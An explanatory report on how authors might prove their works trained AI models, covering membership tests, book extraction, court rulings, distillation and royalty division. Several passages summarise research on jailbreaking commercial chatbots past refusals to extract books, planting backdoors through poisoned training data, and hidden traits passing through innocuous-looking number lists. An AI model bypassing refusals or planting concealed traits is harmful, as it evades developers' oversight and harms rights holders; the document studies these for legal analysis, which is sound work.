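Zhang and colleagues describe a design that does give a reliable false positive rate. Suppose the novelist writes 1,000 meaningless lines of the same kind before her next book comes out. She picks one at random, prints it on the copyright page and locks the other 999 away with a solicitor. When a new chatbot appears, she measures its loss on all 1,000. If the developer never used the book, nothing distinguishes the printed line from the others, and every position in the ranking is equally likely. The chance that the printed line is among the k lowest losses out of N is then

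false positive rate = k / N

If it ranks among the lowest ten, she can report a false positive rate of 1%. She doesn't need to know the rest of the training data, because choosing the line at random gives her the comparison that was missing before. The solicitor's copy protects her against the accusation that she chose the line after seeing the results.

She does need the probabilities the model gives each token, which many companies don't offer. The marker must also leave a detectable trace. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues planted made-up sentences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. They could not detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. With longer sentences repeated 1,000 times, their test ranked a planted sentence above an unplanted one 75% of the time. No publisher would print a made-up sentence 1,000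 times in a novel, and developers routinely delete repeated text before training.

A later method avoids the repetition by spreading the signal over a collection of documents. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi rewrite each document in several ways, publish one version and keep the rest private. They check whether the model gives the published versions higher probabilities than the private ones. The difference for one document may be tiny, but it adds up over hundreds. They detected four test datasets that each appeared once in a small model's training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens. The method could suit a publisher of exam questions better than a novelist, who may not want software to choose among paraphrases of her sentences.

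Contributors could also use poisoning to prove that their work was in a training set. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues altered some training text so that a small language model would answer a secret prompt with a secret sequence, although neither appeared in the text. Altering fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough, and the chance of a model giving the right sequence by accident was below 10⁻⁵⁵. That is very strong evidence, but to get it the contributor would have to plant a backdoor, and a developer might reasonably treat them as an attacker even if the backdoor was harmless.

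All these methods have to be in place before a work is published. For existing works, *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining many weak membership tests over a large set of texts and comparing the results with those for a similar set that the contributor never published. On parts of a public training collection, the method separated the texts a model had trained on from those it had not, with no false positives. The threshold was lenient, however, since a valid test at that level can give a false positive up to one time in ten.

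The unpublished set has to be like the published one in every way that affects the loss. If the novelist wrote 40 short stories and published 20 chosen at random, the other 20 would be a fair comparison, for the same reason as the printed line. More likely, she published the best 20 after an editor had improved them. A model might then find the published stories easier to predict just because they are more polished. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to dataset inference as to tests on a single text.

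Even a sound test leads to false accusations if enough people use it. If 5,000 authors whose books a developer had never used each ran a test with a 1% false positive rate, about 50 would get a positive result. A judge who saw only those 50 could not know about the other 4,950, so a claimant should have to disclose every model and every book she tested.

For works published without a marker, Zhang and colleagues accept one kind of proof, getting the model to reproduce a long passage. A model that had never seen a particular 50-token passage but guessed each token correctly half the time would produce the whole passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so chance is a very poor explanation for a long match. The match could still come from other people's quotations of the work, or be one of the verbatim completions of non-members described earlier.

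### Getting a book out of a model

A long recited passage also supports the presence claim. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) use two terms from machine learning. A model has memorised a text if training left an imprint on its weights strong enough for the model to reproduce the text. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. They point out that "memorisation" is a technical term and should not suggest a person learning something by heart.

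Early researchers measured extraction by prompting a model and checking whether it gave the right text. This misses a lot, because a chatbot picks each token partly at random and may give the exact text only once in several attempts. With access to the weights, a researcher can calculate the probability directly. If the model gives the first token of the passage a probability p₁, the second p₂ once the first is in place, and so on, then

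probability of a 50-token passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

For the result to reach one half, the model must assign each token a probability of about 98.6% on average, which is close to certainty.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Lemley and colleagues applied this to whole books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They moved through each book in small steps, each time giving the model 50 tokens and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure for an earlier Meta model of about the same size was 4.4%. In later work on the paper, the team got Llama 3.1 70B to produce nearly the whole book from its opening words.

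Most books had much lower figures. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta over its training data. The same model can memorise nearly all of one novel and almost nothing of another. Famous books are quoted, pirated and discussed all over the internet, and a model tends to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. The invented novelist's case is probably closer to Kadrey's than to J. K. Rowling's.

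Companies also train commercial chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text, but the weights may still hold it. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial chatbots the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8%, but only after the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals. GPT-4.1 also needed a jailbreak and stopped after 4.0%. An outsider who sees only the output can't tell whether GPT-4.1 had memorised less of the book or was better at refusing.

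The number of attempts matters too. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A passage with a probability of one in a thousand has an even chance of appearing within about 700 attempts. Its appearance would still be good evidence of memorisation, because 50 matching tokens are so unlikely otherwise. But whether a model that produces a passage this rarely "contains a copy" of it is a legal question.

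### Stable Diffusion, ChatGPT and Suno in court

The High Court in London considered that question in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025. Getty first claimed that Stability AI had infringed its copyright by training Stable Diffusion on its photographs. The training probably took place in the United States, and Getty abandoned this claim after the court had heard the evidence. Getty still argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which UK law prohibits importing or dealing in.

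Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the law could apply to something intangible, such as a model. But she held that a model which had never stored or reproduced any of the photographs was not an infringing copy. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in a commentary that the parties had agreed that the weights did not store visual information from the training images, so the judge did not have to decide whether they did.

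That agreement was convenient for Stability, because Carlini, Hayes and colleagues had extracted about a hundred near-copies of training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They had concentrated on the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data, and even among those the rate was only about 0.03%, so Getty might well have found none of its own photographs. But the judgment does not establish that weights can never hold a copy, and a claimant who had extracted her own work would have different facts.

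A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled the other way in GEMA v OpenAI, a case over German song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that ChatGPT gave them almost word for word without internet access, which ruled out retrieval, still a possible explanation in Like Company's case. The court held that the model itself contained reproductions of the memorised lyrics, and that these infringed copyright separately from the chatbot's answers.

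The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against Suno, an American company whose model turns short prompts into songs. According to Conventus Law, Suno accepted that it had trained on six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". GEMA gave the model only the lyrics, the title and a musical style, and got back the original tunes. Lyrics limit where the stresses can fall, but the same words fit many melodies, so the court concluded that the tunes must have come from the model.

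Suno objected that its weights were too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA was claiming only that the weights contained six songs. The court was right, because an average over the whole training set can't be used to estimate how much of a famous work a model holds, as the figures for Harry Potter and *Sandman Slim* show. The court also didn't require an exact copy. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners don't notice.

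The court's treatment of repeated prompts is less convincing. GEMA had entered each prompt, unchanged, between 4 and 176 times before it got a match. The judges reasoned that repetition does not steer the model, since the probabilities stay the same each time. That is true, but more attempts also make a coincidental match more likely. If a model that had not been trained on a song had a 1% chance per attempt of producing a comparable resemblance, 176 attempts would produce at least one about 83% of the time. The real chance of reproducing a whole melody by accident is surely far smaller, so the court's conclusion is probably correct. GEMA could have tested it by entering the same kind of prompts for songs that Suno had not trained on. The court refused to appoint an expert, partly because Suno had offered no other explanation of the resemblance.

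Szpunar discusses the trained model when analysing the copying involved in training. He treats the whole subject as hypothetical in Like Company's case and warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional. He considers training on protected works generally lawful in the EU under the text and data mining exception, which lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis unless the owner has opted out.

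| Case | Evidence about the model | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty v Stability AI, High Court, November 2025 | Both sides agreed that the weights stored no visual information from the photographs | The model is not an infringing copy | Judge gave permission to appeal |
| GEMA v OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | Near-verbatim lyrics without internet access | The model contains reproductions of the lyrics | Under appeal |
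| GEMA v Suno, Munich, July 2026 | Original tunes from prompts that contained no music | The model contains reproductions of the songs | Not final |
| Like Company v Google, Advocate General, November 2026 | Nothing to show training on the articles | Training involves reproduction, but EU law generally allows it | Advisory; judgment to come |

The British and German results differ partly because the evidence differed, but there is also a legal disagreement. The Munich court refused to apply the text and data mining exception to memorised works. In the Suno case it added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. That is hard to reconcile with Szpunar's general rule. If the Court of Justice accepts his advice and declines to answer the training questions, another case will have to resolve the conflict.

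Scholars also disagree about what counts as a reproduction. Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, reports that most German and international scholars count memorisation as reproduction. A minority disagree because nobody can identify which weights hold a particular work. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, criticises the Munich court for treating the mere possibility of reconstructing a work as a copy. Commingling causes the same difficulty in tracing, where a claimant must identify a definite fund. The minority would in effect extend that requirement to copyright, whereas the Munich judges found it enough that the model output the work.

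In December 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. She said in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that the meaning of "infringing copy" was a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers might differ, and that no court had previously considered it for an AI model. Pinsent Masons announced the Court of Appeal hearing in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

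American courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised, but they have rejected the broader argument that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training set. Lemley and Cooper think that, under current law, courts will most likely take a functional approach and find a copy only where it is "straightforward to extract" the work. They consider this an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

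On this approach, Llama 3.1 70B would almost certainly contain a copy of the first Harry Potter book, and Kadrey would have great difficulty proving the same for *Sandman Slim*. Cases in between are harder, because a court would have to decide whether extraction is straightforward if it takes a jailbreak, or 176 attempts. It would also have to decide whether to look at the weights or at the product that people use. A filter that blocks recited text stops the product from giving out the book, but anyone with the weights can run them without the filter. Whether the model contains a copy will affect what a successful claimant can ask for, since she could hardly demand the deletion of a copy that does not exist in the model.

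### Infringement without any effect on the model

A claimant who can prove that the developer copied her work for training may not need to prove anything about the finished model. Thomson Reuters won on this basis against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points decided in each case. Ross hired another company to write questions for training its system and match them with passages from judgments, and this material drew on the headnotes. In February 2025 a federal trial court ruled that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, according to the ABA Journal. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training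 Lawsuit* (2026).

Ross's search engine answered lawyers with passages from the judgments themselves, which are in the public domain. *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, sets out a question on appeal that described the engine as producing "only non-infringing outputs". Users never saw a headnote, and there was no claim that the headnotes were present in the model. But under American law, a claimant establishes infringement by proving that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. Ross had done the copying before the search engine existed, so retraining the engine without the headnotes would not have undone it, even if the search results had stayed exactly the same.

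Ross's main defence was fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, who called training an "intermediate step" towards a competing research service and "minimally transformative at best". The relevant effect is that of the copying on Westlaw's market, and Thomson Reuters didn't have to show how much any headnote had changed the search engine's behaviour.

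Proving that a work was in the training set is much easier than proving that it affected the model's behaviour, which most of the methods described so far could not do. It does not guarantee a win, however. In 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic still settled its case, over the pirated copies it had kept. The judge in the Meta case stressed that the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. In the United States, a novelist who proves that her book was used would therefore probably spend the rest of the case arguing about whether the chatbot's stories compete with hers.

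She would also have to sue in the right place. Getty had evidence that Stability had used its photographs, but that was little help in London if the copying had happened in America. In the Suno case, however, the Munich court applied American law to training in the United States, rejected fair use and banned Suno from copying the six songs for training there. It could do this because a special German rule lets a collecting society bring all its claims against one infringer in the same court. An individual author can't use that rule. It is also unclear whether an American court would enforce the ban.

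## Models trained on another model's outputs

A lawsuit over copying works best against whoever did the copying. Suppose one developer trains model A on the novelist's books. Another company then trains model B on a million short stories generated by A, so her books never enter B's training set. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, served as the teacher for students with as few as 1.5 billion, according to *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026).

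The novelist's inclusion claim is now true only of A. An effect claim against B may still be true, because her books may have changed the stories A wrote. To test it, an expert would have to retrain A without her books, have the new A write another million stories, and train a new B on them, because B's training set contains none of her data to remove. An influence function applied to B would only rank A's stories.

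### A preference for wolves in lists of numbers

B's developer may not be able to remove her influence by deleting every story that resembles her books. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on the lists also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that the effect occurred whether the teacher's trait came from fine-tuning or from an instruction, and that traits also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning. The trait did not pass when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

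Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of them. The student was never given the instruction about the animal. They then tested it 100 times on each of 50 prompts, such as a question about its favourite animal.

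In one setting, the student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Every training prompt in that setting began with a line that identified the student as ChatGPT, although it was a Qwen model. The rate was 13.0% without that line and 0.9% with a line that correctly identified it as Qwen.

The effect also depended on the training method. The researchers mostly used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They could not produce it at all in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, but Cloud's team had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose. It is therefore hard to say how often this happens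 in commercial training. A shared starting model may not always be necessary, since *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found hidden traits passing between different model families.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a single small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about.

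A model with two weights, u and v, shows how training on one subject can change a model's answers on another. Its answer to a question about slang is u, and its answer to a question about numbers is u + v. A and B are both models of this kind, and all their weights start at 0. In the novelist's data, the right answer about slang is 2. Training A on that data raises u to 2 and leaves v at 0, so A's answer about numbers also becomes 2. B's developer then trains it only on A's answer about numbers. The gradient is the same for both weights, so they rise together until each is 1. B now answers 2 about numbers, as intended, but its answer about slang has risen from 0 to 1. If nobody had trained A on the novelist's data, both of B's answers would have stayed at 0.

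A network with different starting weights may use different weights to answer the same questions. If B's answer about numbers equalled v alone, the same training would raise v to 2 and leave B's answer about slang at 0.

The theorem gives the direction of one small step, not how far the student will eventually move. It doesn't guarantee a visible change in behaviour, and in many of Nief's settings there was none.

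### What a search of B's training data would find

In Nief's experiment, the student's training examples were requests to continue a list and the numbers that followed. Searching them for "wolf", or for any text about animals, would find nothing. The same was true of the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to teach a model to answer in German. If a supplier had poisoned A's training data, the company with the leaking chatbot might search B's data for the odd phrase and wrongly conclude that nobody had planted anything.

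The teacher's choice of numbers carries the signal. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and others, who traced it to the few tokens where the teacher and the student would have predicted different numbers. When they left those tokens out of training, the effect disappeared. But an investigator needs access to A to find those tokens.

Egan and colleagues looked for the trait in the weights instead. They used one teacher model to generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tuned the same base model on each, and recorded how the weights changed. The trait should push the weights by a similar amount every time, whereas the skills needed vary from task to task. For example, three datasets might push the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The average push is six times larger for the skill, but dividing each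 average by the variance of the pushes gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

The researchers then amplified the direction they had found until the model started mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. They had not specified which trait to look for. But the method always returns some direction, so a person has to judge whether it represents a trait. Even a clear result would only connect B's behaviour to A, not to the contributor whose data gave A the trait.

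### Inclusion and presence at one remove

A test on a student model can sometimes indicate what was in its teacher's training set. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to infer whether an image classifier's teacher had trained on a particular picture of a red parrot. They used only predictions about ten other pictures, two of them of birds, and were right 73% of the time. They point out that a test on the student can't be more powerful than the best test on the teacher, because the student learned about the teacher's data only through the teacher.

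Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, examined whether tests on a student model can identify examples used to train its teacher. They fine-tuned teacher models on 5,500 examples and distilled them into students using 5,500 different ones. Given one example from the teacher's set and one from outside it, tests on the students ranked the teacher's example higher 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of distillation. The best tests on the teachers themselves did so more than 92% of the time. For pretraining data, tests on the model itself often barely beat guessing, so a test on its student would probably be useless.

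The novelist may have access only to text that A wrote. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this case with film reviews and news articles, and scored 71% and 66% on the same scale. They had to repeat a planted marker eight times as often as they would if they could test the model directly. Strange sentences are the best markers for testing a model, but they worked badly here because the model rarely repeated them in ordinary writing. Markers that began normally and ended strangely worked better. The random line on the novelist's copyright page would therefore probably leave no trace in A's stories.

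The presence claim usually gets weaker too. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on a million web texts, gave it the first 50 tokens of each, and trained a smaller student on its continuations. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that a model of the student's size did not memorise when trained on the originals. The student could reproduce only 50 of those. In another kind of distillation, where the student trained on the original texts to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, it could reproduce 18 of them.

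Translation models gave the opposite result. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations instead of the human ones. The students reproduced the human translations word for word 3.4% more often than models of the same size trained directly on those translations. They were also more likely to produce a memorised translation after seeing only part of the source sentence.

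In both of these studies, the student received some original text, either as openings or as sentences to translate. Zhang's student models trained on separate data but still reproduced about 11% of what their teachers had memorised. If B can recite a page of the novelist's book, she has a presence claim against B's developer, even though the book was never in B's training set. Otherwise, her only basis for a claim is an effect on B that she probably can't measure.

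### The poisonous-tree proposal

American criminal courts generally exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search, a rule known as the "fruit of the poisonous tree". *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, January 2026) proposes a version of this rule for AI training, but no court has to follow it.

The rule would apply only after a court had found that A's developer infringed copyright by training A, and that fair use did not excuse it. Mukherjee and Chang's model case is the trial court's ruling in Thomson Reuters v Ross. The claimant would then have to make an initial showing that B is "principally derived" from A. B would qualify if it started from A's weights, learned from A by distillation, or took a material part of its training data from A's outputs. Mukherjee and Chang do not say what percentage of the training data would count as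 material.

If she succeeds, the court presumes that B is tainted, and B's developer has to answer with evidence. They would also have courts put the burden of persuasion on the developer, because only the developer has the training records. The developer would then lose if the evidence were evenly balanced. American patent law already does something similar when a patented manufacturing process is hidden inside a factory.

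The developer could rebut the presumption in two ways. It could prove that B had an independent lineage, using licences, hashed lists of training files and a history of saved weights. Or it could prove that it had removed A's influence, by retraining B on clean data or by unlearning that independent auditors had verified. Filtering A's outputs would not be enough, and subliminal learning supports that part of the proposal. A developer that could prove neither could face an injunction limited to part of the model, a continuing royalty or, in exceptional cases, an order to destroy the model.

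A finding against A's developer does not automatically bind another company. Mukherjee and Chang say that later claimants could rely on it against the same developer or a closely connected party. That helps if A's developer also made B, but an unrelated company could presumably insist on arguing about A's training again. If A's developer settles before judgment, there may be no finding to rely on.

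Mukherjee and Chang also call their proposal a rule of evidence, but it would make selling B grounds for a lawsuit even if nobody could identify any similarity between B's outputs and the book. A presumption normally helps a claimant prove something the law already requires, such as copying. "Taint" is not currently part of copyright infringement, so the proposal seems to create a new kind of liability.

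### Where property tracing would stop

Tracing works well through long chains of exchanges. If a thief sells a painting, buys a car with the money and then swaps the car for a boat, the owner of the painting can claim the boat. Distillation is different because A's developer gives up neither the books nor A to get the stories. The only exchange is the sale of the stories for money. Even if a court gave the contributor an equitable interest in the stories, it would be simplest for her to trace into the sale price, which A's developer holds. To reach B, she would have to follow the stories to the buyer and then treat B as their substitute, although the buyer did not exchange them for B.

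If a court accepted all that, the good-faith purchaser defence would still protect some people:

| Who has the stories or B | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's developer, training B itself | No | It bought nothing |
| A company that paid for the stories without notice of her claim | Yes | It gave value in good faith |
| A company that paid after learning of a judgment in her favour | No | It had notice |
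| A company that downloaded the stories free | No | It gave nothing for them |
| A hospital that bought a copy of B without notice | Yes | It gave value in good faith |

It is harder to say whether the defence protects buyers who knew only that authors were suing A's developer. In *D'Aloia* the judge expected a recipient to ask questions when a transaction had features that pointed to wrongdoing. If a pending lawsuit counted as such a feature, few companies that buy outputs from the leading developers could use the defence.

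Mukherjee and Chang would apply the presumption in all five cases. Innocence would affect only the remedy, for example by reducing damages. That is closer to copyright law, where an honest copier can still infringe, than to tracing. Unlike an honest copier, though, the company that bought A's stories may not have copied the work.

### How far the taint would spread

The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict poisonous-tree rule in intellectual property could penalise valuable products that do not themselves infringe. He suggested considering the infringer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect the infringement, and how much the final product had contributed. Mukherjee and Chang reject this test for chains of AI models because they think courts could not apply it there. They instead require an earlier judgment and give the developer a chance to rebut.

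These limits don't stop the taint from spreading through later models. Suppose B takes half its training data from A, C takes half from B, D half from C and E half from D. Only a sixteenth of E's data traces back to A, and the novelist's books were a tiny part of A's data. A proportional rule would reduce her share at each step, but under the proposal the presumption against E is as strong as the presumption against B, because each model depends materially on the one before it.

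The Ross case shows how this could cover harmless material. A legal model trained mainly on the public-domain passages that Ross's search engine returned would be "principally derived" from that search engine, even if neither the passages nor the new model contained any text from Thomson Reuters's headnotes.

The proposal also doesn't require measuring the contributor's effect. *Foskett* didn't either, but the purchasers there could show which premiums their money had paid. Here the claimant proves that her book went into A and that A's outputs went into B, and the court presumes that the book affected B. Subliminal learning can't supply the missing evidence, because the traits in those experiments were preferences and habits. Copyright protects the novelist's wording, and nobody has shown that her sentences can pass from A to B through lists of numbers.

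Requiring B's developer to disclose the model's training history would solve much of the evidence problem without these difficulties. The novelist could then find out whether B came from A, but she would still have to prove that B contains her work or behaves differently because of it.

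## Dividing a model's value among its contributors

Contributors who can't prove that their data affected a model may still be paid if there is an agreed rule for dividing the money. In the settlement of Bartz v Anthropic, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A federal judge approved the terms in July 2026.

### Equal payment for every book

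According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the fund, after fees and costs, is split equally among the claimed books on a list of 482,460 whose owners had registered the copyright in time. By April 2026, 440,490 of the listed books had been claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), a blog post for authors, reproduces a calculation that this comes to $3,127 a book. If every listed book had been claimed, each would have received about $2,855. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that a first instalment of $2,203.56 a book went out in the week of 23 November.

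A listed picture book therefore earns as much as a listed encyclopaedia. By default, the author and publisher split the payment equally if their contract is still in force. This benefits publishers with many titles. Writer Beware estimates that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles, will receive about $21 million.

An author also gets the same payment whether or not Anthropic trained a model on her book. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train its Claude chatbot, but in the settlement Anthropic represents that no part of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any language model it has released commercially. In return for the payment, the author gives up her claims over the past downloading and copying of her book, but keeps any claim over what Anthropic's models output.

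Equal shares are reasonable for settling a claim about copying, because American law sets statutory damages for each work infringed. The $3,000 figure is four times the usual minimum of $750. It is a settlement price, so it can't be used to estimate what a book adds to a model.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide jointly produced value in 1953. Imagine the contributors joining one at a time, and record how much each raises the total on joining. Then repeat this for every possible order and average the results:

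contributor's share = average over all orders of (value just after she joins − value just before)

Suppose contributors A and B supply equivalent data. Either set alone is worth 10 to the developer, and the two together are still worth 10. C's data adds 2 whatever else the developer has, so all the data is worth 12. C's leave-one-out effect is 2, but A's and B's are both zero because each can replace the other. Paying contributors according to these effects would distribute only 2 of the 12.

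The contributors can join in six possible orders. A adds 10 in the three orders where it joins before B and nothing in the other three, so its average is 5, and so is B's. C adds 2 in every order.

| Rule | A | B | C | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 2 | not counted |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 2 | not counted |
| Shapley value, B registered under two names | 3.33 | 6.67 | 2 | not counted |
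| Shapley value, developer counted as a contributor | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1 | 7.67 |

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount get the same share, and anyone who never adds anything gets nothing. If the value is the sum of two separate values, such as sales in two countries, each contributor's share is also the sum of her shares in the two.

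None of these conditions prevents B from cheating. In the third row, B submits a second copy of its data under another name. Three contributors now seem to supply the same data, so each gets a third of the 10, and B collects two thirds. With nine names, B would get 9 and A would get 1. Splitting the data is less profitable than copying it. If B submitted a different half under each of two names, and each half was worth 5, B's two shares would still add up to 5.

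A developer could stop this by checking identities and removing duplicates, but many real authors are also close substitutes for each other. If a thousand detective novelists could each have taught the chatbot to construct a plot, the Shapley value would give each of them a thousandth of what that skill is worth. *How Artists and Fans Became Powerless* (McGlynn, 2026) describes musicians in a similar position, who are increasingly easy to replace individually although they are essential as a group.

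The last row of the table is a bigger problem for contributors. It counts the developer as a contributor and gives it nearly two thirds of the value, because the data is worth nothing without the developer's engineers and computers. The formula is the same whether or not the developer is counted, so the Shapley value can't settle how much of a model's income belongs to its data suppliers as a group. Someone has to decide that before using the formula to divide the suppliers' share among them.

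The Shapley value is also only sometimes useful for dividing blame. If two suppliers each deliver enough poisoned documents to plant the same backdoor, it assigns half the blame to each, which seems fair. But in the experiment where poisoned number lists taught a model German only when mixed with clean ones, it would also assign half the blame to the innocent supplier of the clean lists, because neither set worked without the other.

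### Estimating it for a real model

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the value of every possible combination of contributors, and each combination would need its own trained model. Three contributors have eight combinations, counting the empty one, and 20 have about a million. For the books on the Anthropic list, the number of combinations has about 145,000 digits.

Ghorbani and Zou's *Data Shapley* (2019) made the calculation practical for small models by sampling. Its main method puts the training examples in a random order, retrains as it adds each one, and records the change in the model's test score. It stops early when further examples hardly change the score, then repeats with new orders and averages the changes for each example. A faster version makes one pass through the data in each random order and credits every example with the change in the score after its update.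 Both require far too much computation for a large language model. A small contributor's effect would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

Other researchers found shortcuts. For classifiers that label an item by looking at its nearest neighbours, Jia and others showed in 2019 how to compute the exact value by sorting the data instead of going through the combinations. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), Wang, Mittal and others avoided retraining. At each update, their method uses gradients to estimate how much each example in the batch improved the model on a chosen test, then adds up these estimates over the run.

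The one-run method takes little enough computation to use while training a language model, but it values data in the order the model saw it, whereas the original Shapley value averages over all possible orders. If A's novel and B's identical copy arrive in different batches, the model may have learned most of the book by the time it reaches the second copy. The publisher whose copy came first could then earn much more simply because of how the developer shuffled the data.

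Under all these methods, a contributor's share also depends on how the developer tests the model. A detective novelist would get a larger share if the test measured the quality of crime stories than if it measured the quality of computer code. Ideally, the developer would measure the income that a model trained on each combination of contributors' data would have earned, but nobody can observe the income of models that were never trained.

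### Music royalties

Music companies have gone further than book publishers towards paying contributors according to their influence. The music industry already keeps records of who owns and contributed to each song, which is one reason *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (Michigan Public, 2026) treats the industry as a test case.

In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM announced a licence for AI music companies. Desmarais (2025) reported that the first licensee, the start-up Songfox, would use software from another company, Sureel, to trace AI-generated music back to human works. Sureel's software has to be part of the model's training, so STIM can't use it to collect money from developers who trained their models without it.

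STIM divides payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, as with the books in the Anthropic settlement. Payment for generated music is meant to follow attribution, with more going to works that had more influence on the output. If the attribution scores are not reliable enough, STIM will instead use information about how the AI service used the works in training. It calls attribution "a relatively new and untested method" and initially requires licensees to submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology.

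CISAC, the international body for collecting societies, is less cautious. Its announcement, *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, says that attribution makes revenues "auditable in real time". An auditor could confirm that STIM had paid each songwriter according to the scores. Checking whether the scores were right would require a different test, such as retraining a small model without one publisher's catalogue and seeing whether the model's songs changed as predicted.

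SOCAN, the Canadian society for songwriters and music publishers, made a similar agreement with the company Musical AI in July 2026. According to ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026), the company's reports on which works influenced a song can be used in royalty calculations. Creators have to opt in. The headline of Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) suggests payments are some way off.

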